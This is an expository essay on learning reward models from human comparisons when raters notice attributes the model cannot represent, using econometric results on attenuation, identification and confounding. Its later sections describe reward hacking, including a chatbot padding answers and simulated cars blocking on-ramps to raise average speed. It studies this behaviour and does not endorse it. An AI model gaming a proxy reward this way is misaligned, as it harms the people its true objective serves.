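# Learning human rewards when raters perceive attributes the learner cannot represent

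## Ratings as choices: the model behind learned rewards

Reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system until its behaviour scores highly. For chess, the function is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, so developers show people samples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a function, called a reward model, to the answers. Fitting a reward model and then training the system with it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

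A reward model can only use what its inputs contain. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may care a great deal that one of them is wrong, even when the numbers that represent the answers don't capture the error. Economists who estimate demand have faced a similar problem for decades, because car buyers notice comfort and style that no data set lists. They have worked out what goes wrong in their estimates and developed corrections, which are relevant to reward learning because the two fields fit the same statistical model.

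### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better clip. One neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, another learned to act to increase that reward, and contractors then compared clips of the new behaviour. With about an hour of human time, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

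For chatbots, people compare written answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model from these comparisons. A developer attaches a small linear layer to a language model. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (its final hidden state), and the linear layer turns that list into one score. The training data are pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

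The statistics are much older. Koyejo's lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, trace them from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s, through Duncan Luce's work on choice in 1959, to the economist Daniel McFadden, who forecast demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it existed and later won a Nobel prize for the theory. In a random utility model, each option has a utility for the person choosing, who takes the option with the highest utility, and the analyst sees only part of what determines that utility. Utility is the economists' word for what reinforcement learning calls reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the decision follows from everything the chooser knows and looks random only to an observer who knows less.

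### The notation, with one example

Call the person who compares behaviours the rater, and the statistical model that infers a reward from the comparisons the learner. The utility of a behaviour to a rater is

U = w·x + ξ + ε

Here x lists the represented attributes, the properties of the behaviour that the learner's representation contains. The weights w are how much each attribute matters, and w·x is the weighted sum of the attributes. The term ξ (xi) is the value raters place on the omitted attributes, which they perceive but the representation lacks. Because ξ is already a value, it needs no weight. The last term, ε, is taste noise, the part of a single judgement that is particular to that rater and occasion.

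The learner observes neither ξ nor ε, but only ε acts as noise that is new with each judgement and averages out when many people rate the same pair. ξ is part of the behaviour, so it is the same every time anyone rates it.

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a factual question. Answer A is correct and has 300 words, while answer B is wrong and has 500. The representation includes length, in hundreds of words, but not correctness. Raters like length a little (w = 0.5 per hundred words) and correctness more (ξ = 2 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Ignoring noise, A is worth 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and B is worth 2.5 + 0 = 2.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, so strictly, ξ is the value of what raters take for correctness.

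### The logit and its loss

Write V for w·x + ξ, the utility without the noise. A rater prefers A when V_A + ε_A exceeds V_B + ε_B, that is, when the difference in noise is too small to overturn the difference in V. How often this happens depends on the distribution of ε. The standard assumption is that the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, and so

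P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Economists call this model the binary logit, and in the literature on ratings it is called the Bradley-Terry model. The log odds that a rater prefers A to B equal A's utility minus B's. In the example the difference is 1, so 73% of raters prefer the correct answer. Normally distributed noise would give Thurstone's model instead, whose curve has nearly the same shape.

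To fit the model, the learner needs a scoring function r, and since it has no access to ξ, it can only use some function of x. Take r = w·x. The probability that the model assigns to one observed rating is the formula above with r(chosen) − r(rejected) in place of the difference in V. Multiplying these probabilities over all ratings gives the likelihood of the data. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a quantity to minimise:

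loss = −Σ log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the loss that Lambert derives for reward models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as the most common one. Training a reward model with it amounts to maximum likelihood for a binary logit, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Christiano and colleagues used the same loss with small changes. They scored a clip by summing the reward at each moment, and they allowed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

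Suppose the learner minimizes the loss on many ratings of answers A and B alone. The true weight of 0.5 gives A a 27% chance of winning, but A wins 73% of the time. The loss is lowest at w = −0.5, which predicts exactly 73%. This weight implies that the raters dislike length, although they like it. Real training sets contain many pairs, so the error in the weight depends on how correctness and length vary together across them. When r is linear, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences in x between chosen and rejected answers, so anything that influences the ratings is either attributed to those differences or left unexplained.

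Theory for reward models usually assumes that this difficulty does not arise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural network trained with this loss learns to predict the true preference probabilities as the data grow. The proof assumes that the true reward is a function of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each answer. In the notation above, this means that either ξ is zero or x fully determines it. The paper also attributes the randomness in ratings to biases of individual annotators, drawn anew for each comparison. An error that every annotator spots would violate that assumption.

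### Location and scale

Adding 10 to the utility of every answer changes no rater's choice, because choices depend only on differences in utility. The data therefore can't determine the level of the reward, and the analyst has to pick one. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. Rawat gives a small example in which the prompt is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the two possible answers are to keep the engine or replace it. The rewards he recovers from preferences are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, yet they imply exactly the right preference probabilities. Such errors don't harm a system that chooses among answers to a given prompt, but they mean that a raw score can't be read as an absolute measure of quality,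 a caution also found in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning.

Choices do not determine the scale of the weights either. Multiplying w, ξ and ε by ten changes no one's choices. The usual convention fixes the spread of the taste noise, so every weight is measured relative to that noise. If two groups of raters have identical tastes but the second group's noise has twice the spread, the second group's estimated weights will be half as large. The ratios between weights stay the same, so they are safer to compare across data sets. An omitted attribute can shrink the weights in much the same way, by adding variance that the learner treats as noise, an effect called attenuation.

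### How an attribute goes missing

Sometimes nobody recorded the attribute. A car data set may list horsepower and price but not how solid the doors feel. Economists usually mean this case when they speak of unobserved choice characteristics, which Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) cover in their lecture notes on discrete choice. The chatbot equivalent would be a data set in which raters heard and judged spoken answers but only the transcripts were stored. Reprocessing the transcripts can't recover the tone of voice. The analyst must collect new data or infer the value of the missing attribute from the choices.

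In robotics, an attribute that raters perceive is often in the raw data but missing from the learner's feature list. Before the work of Christiano and colleagues, researchers commonly assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. A designer might include the robot's speed and its distance from the table but forget the tilt of the cup it carries, even though the sensors record the tilt. Adding the missing feature fixes the problem, but only if someone notices the omission.

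Failures are harder to see when the representation is learned. An encoder is a network that turns text or images into a list of numbers, and it may give two different items the same list. If it maps "the treaty dates from 1648" and "the treaty dates from 1658" to the same x, then w·x is equal for the two sentences whatever w is, and the learner predicts an even split even if every rater picks the first. A more flexible function of x does not help, because it receives identical inputs. The encoder has to change. Developers commonly change it by training the whole language model along with the final layer, but then the ratings have to include pairs where the rater's choice depends on the distinction. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the model may learn preferences about format and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

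In all three situations, the rater perceives more than the learner represents. The problem is different when raters have less information than the system, for instance because they watch through a single badly placed camera.

### What unlimited ratings would settle

More data can close some of these gaps but never others. Econometricians use the concept of identification to distinguish the two. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a parameter as identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. This question comes before the choice of estimation method, because no estimator can converge on a value that the data do not single out. The answer always depends on a model, and Lewbel insists that this is true even for randomised experiments.

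Unlimited ratings of answers A and B would reveal that A wins 73% of the time. Under the logit model, this means the difference in total utility, V_A − V_B, is 1, but it doesn't determine how that difference divides between length and correctness. A length weight w of 0.5 with a correctness bonus of 2 yields 73%, and so does a weight of −0.5 with no bonus. These two accounts are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same data. To identify w, the analyst needs an assumption about how ξ relates to x across many answers, or a source of variation in length unrelated to correctness.

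Even total utilities can be estimated only where raters judge the same items repeatedly. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. On a public chatbot leaderboard, 130 language models were in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, which is ample for estimating a separate constant for each model. In the usual reward-modelling data set, each answer appears in only one comparison. A single win or loss reveals little about an answer, so the learner must also use comparisons of other answers with similar x, which lets the omitted attribute affect its estimates.

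### Predicting, explaining and optimising

How much an unidentified weight matters depends on what the reward model is for. It may not matter at all for predicting ratings of behaviours like those already rated. For example, if correct answers in the pool tend to be longer, the fitted weight on length will absorb part of the value of correctness. This will improve predictions as long as new answers come from the same pool.

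Recovering the weights themselves is harder, but economists do it to forecast what happens under unprecedented conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past sales give little evidence of how Danes would buy under a low tax. A study by Gillingham and colleagues first estimated buyers' preferences and then computed the market under other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. These forecasts would have been unreliable if the estimated weight on price had also included the value of comfort that the data didn't record.

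RLHF has a third aim, which is to rank the behaviours a system produces after optimising the learned reward. In one respect this is less demanding than recovering the weights, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, any score that puts the answers in the right order is enough. But the order has to hold for answers unlike the rated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that optimisation moves the system towards outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and good prediction on that data does not guarantee good prediction on these outputs. For example, a chatbot rewarded for length can pad its answers without making them more correct, which breaks the association that made length a useful predictor.

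Experiments support the distinction between predicting and ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much language models improved when trained on them. Accuracy on a general benchmark, RewardBench2, was a much poorer guide to that improvement than accuracy on the training prompts, and was even negatively correlated with it. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar performance across 12 simulated control tasks. Neither experiment was designed to remove an attribute that raters care about, so they are evidence that success at predicting and success at ranking can differ, but not that omitted attributes are the reason.

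Exact weights would not be enough for this third aim either. A learner that represents only length, with the true weight w = 0.5, scores the long wrong answer at 2.5 and the short correct one at 1.5. An economist studying a car tax often needs only the weights, because the tax changes a car's price but not its comfort. But optimising a chatbot changes length and correctness together. Ranking the resulting answers requires w·x + ξ, including the ξ of answers no rater has yet seen.

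## A simulated choice with an unrelated attribute left out

An omitted attribute does less damage when it is unrelated to the represented ones. In the example of the two chatbot answers, the wrong answer was also the longer one, so a learner that had only length gave length a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose instead that correctness is unrelated to length. Raters compare many pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The longer answer always has 200 extra words, and it is correct half the time. As before, the extra words are worth 1 and correctness is worth 2. When the longer answer is correct, its total advantage is 3 and raters choose it 95% of the time. When it is wrong, its advantage is −1 and they choose it 27% of the time. Overall, they choose the longer answer in 61% of comparisons. The learner converts 61% into log odds of 0.45 and attributes them all to the 200 words, which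 gives a weight of 0.23 per hundred words, compared with the true weight of 0.5.

The weight now has the right sign but is less than half as large as it should be, and more ratings of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

### The rescaling factor

Linear regression doesn't have this problem. Suppose raters could report each answer's utility as a number on a common scale, and an analyst regressed those numbers on length alone. By the formula in Greene's textbook chapter on discrete choice, the estimated weight on length would on average equal the true weight plus a bias term. The bias is the weight on the omitted attribute times the slope from regressing that attribute on length. If the attribute is unrelated to length, that slope is zero, so omitting the attribute makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

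Comparisons reveal only which of two utilities is larger, and this changes the result. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, derived by how much. Write Δ for the difference between answers A and B. A rater prefers A when

w·Δx + Δξ + Δε > 0

Suppose first that the learner has Δξ, so the only noise is Δε, with standard deviation s. Choices don't determine the scale of utility, so the model sets the standard deviation of the noise to a conventional value, C. In the probit model, which assumes normal noise, C is 1. In the logit model, it is π/√3, or about 1.81. The estimated weight is w·C/s.

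Now remove Δξ from the data. For any single pair it is a fixed number, but the learner fits one weight to many pairs, and among pairs with the same Δx the value of Δξ varies just as noise would. Because Δξ is unrelated to Δx, its variance simply adds to that of the noise, and the unexplained part of utility has variance s² + var(Δξ). The model still sets the standard deviation of whatever it can't explain to C, so the estimated weight becomes w·C/√(s² + var(Δξ)). Dividing this by the first estimate, and measuring utility in the model's own units so that s = C, gives

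λ = 1 / √(1 + var(Δξ)/C²)

Yatchew and Griliches called λ the rescaling factor. It multiplies every weight equally and is below 1 whenever the omitted attribute matters. If the omitted attribute varies as much as the taste noise, λ is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The derivation tracks variances but ignores the shape of the noise. This is harmless in a probit model with a normally distributed Δξ, because the sum of two independent normal variables is normal. In a logit model, adding Δξ generally makes the noise non-logistic, and measuring how much this matters requires a simulation.

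### Cramer's simulation

Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, simulated yes-or-no choices from two unrelated, normally distributed attributes, each with a true weight of 1, plus logistic noise. The attributes and the noise each had a variance of 3.29, the variance of standard logistic noise. The simulated person said yes when the sum of the three was positive. Cramer drew 100 samples of 3,000 observations and fitted two logits to each, one with both attributes and one without the second. The formula predicts that leaving out the second attribute shrinks the first attribute's weight to 0.70 (Cramer's rounding).

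The average estimate was 1.000 with both attributes and 0.664 with only one. The predicted rescaling, by a factor of 0.70, explains most of the drop. Cramer attributes the remaining factor of 0.95 (0.664 divided by 0.700) to the altered shape of the noise. He then gave the omitted attribute other distributions, all with the same variance so that the predicted factor stayed the same.

| Distribution of the omitted attribute | Mean estimated weight (true value 1) | Average effect on choice probability, ratio of short to full model |
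|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.664 | 1.001 |
| Logistic | 0.680 | 0.999 |
| Two values, equally likely | 0.606 | 1.000 |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.687 | 0.999 |
| Lognormal | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Two values, split 20/80 | 0.677 | 0.996 |

The formula is least accurate for an attribute with two equally likely values, such as correctness in the chatbot example. There it predicts a factor of 0.67, but the actual factor was 0.45. The gap is wider than in Cramer's simulation because every chatbot pair had the same moderate difference in length. A very large difference would outweigh correctness, and Cramer's samples include some differences that large, which makes the average shrinkage milder.

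The last column of the table gives the average partial effect. In a logit, the probability of a yes rises with an attribute at a rate of P(1 − P) times the weight, where P is the current probability. The average of this rate over the sample was 0.129 in both the full and the short model. The weight fell by a third in the short model, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, where P(1 − P) is largest, and the two changes cancelled out. Wooldridge, in *Binary Response Models*, shows that the cancellation is exact for a probit with a normally distributed omitted variable. For the logit, Cramer had simulations but no proof.

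### What the shrunken weights are good for

Wooldridge argues that attenuation is not really a problem, because the shrunken weights have the right signs and ratios and predict average responses correctly. Cramer adds that they preserve the ranking of cases by predicted probability, which is all a marketing department needs to pick its most likely customers. These results are for choices between two options. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) warns that when people choose among several, leaving out a predictor moves probability between the alternatives in more complicated ways.

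Predictions for individual cases get much worse. In one of Cramer's samples, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17 when he dropped the second attribute. Wooldridge points out that the short model also fails to recover the effect of an attribute with the omitted one held fixed. In the chatbot example, the short model correctly predicts that the longer answer wins 61% of the time on average. But if two answers are equally correct and one is 200 words longer, raters choose the longer one 73% of the time, while the model still predicts 61%.

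Omitted attributes, like unequal taste noise, also distort comparisons between data sets. Suppose a company collects ratings of short factual answers and of long essays, and the estimated weight on politeness is 1.0 for the answers and 0.7 for the essays. Raters may care less about politeness in essays, or the essays may differ more in attributes that the representation lacks. Similarly, if all the old weights grow when someone adds a feature to a reward model, the reason may be only that the model now omits less. Economists looked for conditions under which omitting an unrelated attribute would not change the weights, but according to Cramer's *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005), one of them described his own condition as having no practical use.

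### A smaller reward acts like a larger penalty

Wooldridge's reassurance is about probabilities. RLHF uses the fitted score itself, so its size can matter. Developers rarely let a system maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives the distribution, or policy, that strikes the best balance:

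π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β)

If attenuation shrinks r to 0.7r, the exponent becomes 0.7r/β, which equals r/(1.43β). The true reward would produce the same policy with a penalty 1.43 times as large. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5, the better answer is 88% likely under the true reward and 80% likely under the shrunken one.

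A developer who tunes β by looking at the results will correct for uniform shrinkage, even without knowing about it. The shrinkage is a danger when the developer reuses a β from a setting where rewards had a different scale. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner the way one trains a language model, describes the same effect from another cause. Its training algorithm had a normalisation step that at least doubled the reward signal. Removing that step without adjusting β would have let the penalty dominate and suppressed improvement.

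Attenuation also makes each rating less informative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) imitates this effect by adding noise to simulated preference labels. Doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in reward, which lowers the accuracy of labels for a pair from 90% to 75%, for example. In a small grid world, the method under test performed as well with 10% more noise, but worse with twice the noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calculates that the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of the factor that multiplies the reward differences, so halving the differences quadruples the labels needed.

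### Uneven shrinkage

So far λ has been the same everywhere, but raters may respond to omitted attributes much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose a probit has noise variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and the representation captures everything that raters care about on arithmetic prompts. The omitted variance there is 0 and the estimated weight is 1. If the omitted variance is 3 on medical prompts, the estimated weight there is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. A reward model that takes the prompt as an input can learn both values, and the resulting policy behaves as if the KL penalty were twice as large on medical prompts. No single β corrects this. The shrinkage does not come from uncertainty about the weight and would remain with unlimited data, even though some caution may seem welcome where the representation is poor.

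Some training algorithms remove such differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt cancels in this division, so the halved medical rewards would have the same effect on the policy as full-size ones. But the division also changes how much each prompt counts in training. *Plan-R1* removed it because groups with unsafe trajectories had more variable rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation reduced their influence.

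Another remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale. Binary choices identify only the reward difference divided by that scale. The researchers convert each stated strength into a margin, in fixed reward units, which the model subtracts from the reward difference before dividing by the scale. They prove that, given the resulting scores, the margins determine the scale unless each answer can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between two answers' numbers. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C do not determine the scale, because assigning 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C reproduces them. If the last margin were 1, no such numbers would exist, and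 the margins would determine the scale.

A single comparison can never pass this test, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of answers. They therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They compare their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their best variant beat DPO in 68% of judgements on one set of prompts and 65% on another. That variant also used the margins and adjusted for length, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the estimated scale. They don't claim that the estimated scale is the raters' true noise.

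If the multiplier differs between pairs of answers to the same prompt, even the ranking can be wrong. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is best and C is worst. Raters on the whole prefer the better answer in every pair, but they are far more attentive when comparing B with C than when comparing A with C. B therefore beats C by a much wider margin than A does, and the Bradley-Terry fit places B above A. Xing's multipliers come from limited attention, but an omitted attribute produces similar ones if it varies more for some kinds of pair than for others. Xing also found that votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard contain more circular preferences than sampling error can explain. No single score can reproduce these preferences, though limited attention is only one possible cause.

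Econometricians have long known about the general problem. Greene reports a second result of Yatchew and Griliches, that probit and logit estimates are inconsistent (they converge on wrong values) when the noise variance differs between observations. Wooldridge adds that if the variance depends on a represented attribute, raising that attribute can move the choice probability in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

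### Leaving the link unknown

The logit assumes a particular curve, the link function, for turning differences in reward into choice probabilities. An omitted attribute flattens this curve and changes its shape. Kallus assumes only that the curve never slopes downwards, and estimates it together with the policy. This gives a single-index model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the pair only through the difference in reward, the index. One of his methods finds the best-fitting curve for each candidate policy. Another estimates the curve by regressing choices on the index. The third avoids estimating the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs, because a larger difference in reward should produce a more lopsided vote.

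Reward differences have to add up, which limits how the reward can be stretched even when the curve is unknown. If A exceeds B by 1 and B exceeds C by 1, then A exceeds C by 2. If someone squared all the differences, a suitable change in the curve would restore the same probabilities, but the squares are 1, 1 and 4, which don't add up. With at least three answers per prompt and enough variety among them, the only stretching that respects addition is multiplication by a constant. Kallus can therefore recover the reward up to one positive scale, common to all prompts, and a separate constant for each prompt. Neither affects the policy once the developer fixes a KL budget, meaning the total distance the policy may move from the reference model, and chooses β to use it up, so the factor of 0.7 disappears.

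Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences whose link was an even mixture of two logistic curves, shifted by equal amounts in opposite directions. An omitted attribute with two equally likely values would produce exactly this link. With no shift, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got worse even at a fixed KL budget, while the regression-based method stayed ahead throughout. These results are less reassuring than Cramer's, partly because the omitted influence was much stronger, at up to 6 units on the logit scale in either direction, compared with 1.8 in Cramer's two-valued case. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which used a reward model and artificial noise in place of human raters, showed a similar pattern.

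Using one curve for all comparisons still assumes that, when an attribute is omitted, Δξ + Δε has the same distribution for every prompt and every value of the represented attributes. Cramer's simulation satisfies this assumption, but the arithmetic and medical prompts violate it because the curve is half as steep when the omitted variance is 3 as when it is 0.

Kallus also considers a weaker condition, that the noise has a median of zero for every pair, though its spread can vary between pairs. The majority then always favours the answer with the higher reward, but we can learn little more from the data than the sign of each difference, and many different rewards give the same signs. If the reward is linear in x, the signs can be enough to recover the weights up to scale, but learning is slow, since halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Even this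 condition fails if correct answers tend to be longer, because the median of Δξ shifts with length.

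## Two reward functions that fit the same ratings

In the first chatbot example, the ratings of a single pair of answers fitted both a positive and a negative weight on length. Rating more pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity if an omitted attribute is correlated with length. In the example below, raters in two worlds have opposite tastes in length but give identical ratings, however many pairs they judge.

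### The same choices from opposite tastes

Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let it be the only represented attribute. In world 1, raters like length. They also like a friendly tone, which the representation lacks and which is unrelated to length. Leaving out taste noise, the utility of an answer is

V = x + h

where h is the value of its tone. Within a pair of answers, the difference in h has variance 3.

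In world 2, raters dislike length, but they like answers that cover the question fully, and longer answers tend to cover more:

V = −x + 2q, where q = x + v

Here q is coverage, which the representation lacks, and v is the part of coverage that is unrelated to length. Within a pair, the difference in v has variance 0.75. In the earlier notation, the omitted value ξ is h in world 1 and 2q in world 2. All the quantities are normally distributed, h and v have mean zero, and the difference in taste noise has variance 1, so this is a probit model.

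Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B. In world 1, A's advantage is 1 + Δh + Δε, which has mean 1 and variance 3 + 1 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. Raters choose A when this advantage is positive, which happens with probability Φ(1/2) = 0.69, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In world 2, replacing q with x + v gives V = −x + 2x + 2v = x + 2v. A's advantage is 1 + 2Δv + Δε, with mean 1 and variance 4 × 0.75 + 1 = 4, so the probability is again 0.69. Both worlds give Φ(Δx/2) for every difference in length, so a learner that fits a probit to either set of ratings will find a weight of 0.5 on length.

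Suppose someone pads an answer with 100 extra words that change neither its tone nor its coverage. When raters compare the padded version with the original, only the word count and the taste noise differ. The padded version wins with probability Φ(1) = 0.84 in world 1 and Φ(−1) = 0.16 in world 2. A developer deciding whether to pad answers needs this probability, but the original ratings fit both values equally well. An experiment that edits answers in this way would show which value is right.

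### The bias from a correlated omission

The general formula splits the omitted value into a part that follows x and a part that does not:

ξ = δx + η

The slope δ is how much ξ rises, on average, with each unit of x, and η is unrelated to x. Total utility is then (w + δ)x + η, and with normal η and taste noise of variance 1, the weight that a probit converges on is

(w + δ) / √(1 + var(Δη))

The numerator contains the same bias as a linear regression. The denominator is Yatchew and Griliches's rescaling, in Cramer's form, applied only to the part of the omitted value that x doesn't predict. The formula gives (1 + 0)/√4 = 0.5 in world 1 and (−1 + 2)/√4 = 0.5 in world 2. A true weight of −10 with δ = 11 would also fit. The two errors can cancel, since when w = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the estimate equals the true weight of 0.5.

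Confounding is the mixing of one attribute's effect with another's. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the absence of confounding as an assumption behind learning a reward from preferences, and points out that a user's unrecorded expertise could violate it.

A developer might look for confounding by adding a feature and checking whether the weight on length changes. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, warn that such a change has no simple interpretation. In world 1, adding tone raises the weight on length from 0.5 to 1 only by removing the attenuation. In world 2, adding coverage lowers the weight from 0.5 to −1. To separate attenuation from confounding, the developer can first add only v, the part of coverage that length doesn't predict. This raises the weight to 1, again by removing the attenuation.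 Replacing v with full coverage then lowers the weight from 1 to −1, entirely because of confounding.

### What repeated ratings reveal

If raters judge each pair only once, the ratings also fit a third explanation, in which raters care only about length, with a weight of 0.5. Every pair with a length difference of 100 words would then split 69 to 31. In worlds 1 and 2, 69% is only the average across such pairs. When the omitted part favours the longer answer by one standard deviation (1.73), the total difference is 2.73 and the longer answer wins 99.7% of the time. When it favours the shorter answer by as much, the longer answer wins 23% of the time. Many ratings of the same pairs would reveal this variation.

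Even two ratings per pair can provide evidence of an omitted attribute. If only length and taste noise mattered, two raters comparing answers of equal length would agree half the time. In worlds 1 and 2 they agree 77% of the time, because both respond to the same omitted attribute. This inference requires the taste noise to be independent between ratings of the same pair. Wooldridge calls the corresponding assumption for repeated observations of one person very strong, and independence would fail here if one rater judged the pair twice with the same personal taste.

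With enough ratings, the analyst can compute the difference in total utility for each pair from its win rate. Plotting these differences against the differences in length gives a line with slope w + δ = 1 and a scatter of variance var(Δη) = 3, so repeated ratings undo the attenuation. But the slope and the scatter are the same in both worlds. A longer answer with a total advantage of 2.73 may have gained 1 from length and 1.73 from tone, or lost 1 from length and gained 3.73 from coverage.

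More ratings do not resolve this because an answer's length is the same in every rating. Wooldridge analyses panel data in which a person's circumstances vary from year to year while an unobserved trait stays constant. Adding each person's average circumstances to the model absorbs the part of the trait that is correlated with them, and the year-to-year changes then identify their weight. If a circumstance never changes, as length never does, its coefficient mixes its own effect with that of the trait, and Wooldridge leaves the interpretation to the analyst.

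Demand estimation has the same limit. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (Berry and Haile, 2022) studies data on many individual buyers in each of several markets. Within one market, buyers differ in income and family size while each product's price and unrecorded quality stay fixed. Comparing these buyers' choices shows a great deal about taste and halves the number of instruments needed (outside variables that shift an attribute such as price without otherwise affecting choice). But data from a single market do not identify demand in their model, because the data never show a product's price changing while its quality stays the same. Berry and Haile warn that studies of one market may depend on assumptions about functional form that seem to be only conveniences.

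Total utilities are enough to pick the best of the answers that raters have already judged, but training produces new ones.

### How optimisation breaks the correlation

A chatbot rewarded for length can write longer answers by covering more of the question or by padding. Suppose each extra 100 words adds k units of coverage, and k averages 1 among the rated answers. In world 2, an extra 100 words changes utility by −1 + 2k, so longer answers are better only if k is above 0.5. With pure padding, k is 0 and every extra 100 words lowers utility by 1. The reward model gives no credit for coverage, so the reward doesn't keep k near 1, and padding is usually easier to write. In world 1, the same training would raise utility whatever k is, as long as tone did not suffer.

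*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this loss of correlation. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across a base policy's behaviour, such as that of the chatbot before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. If length differences in the example have variance 1, length has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5 with total utility in both worlds. By this definition, length is an equally good proxy in both, although padding helps in one and harms in the other.

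Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. A pandemic simulator, in which the policy set the level of lockdown, had an omitted attribute in the strict sense because the proxy left out the political cost. The true reward fell from −12.3 to −29.6.

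Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the policy for moving away from the base policy. RLHF already does this with a KL penalty on the choice of actions, but small changes in actions can add up to very different situations. They therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. With the best penalty of this kind, the traffic policy achieved over four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward, but the pandemic policy achieved only about a fifth (−10.2, compared with −2.7 for training on the true reward). Staying close to the base policy prevented the harm but could not add the missing political cost to the reward. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer normally can't do.

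### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The problem in world 2 is the wrong sign on the weight for length. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that leaving out attributes can be disastrous even when every weight has the right sign.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. A robot receives an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually pushes the objective as high as the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value.

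Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement, it sets those two to 7.07 each and the other two to 0, so utility is 14.1. If revenue and engagement had started at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, utility would have fallen from 18 to 14.1.

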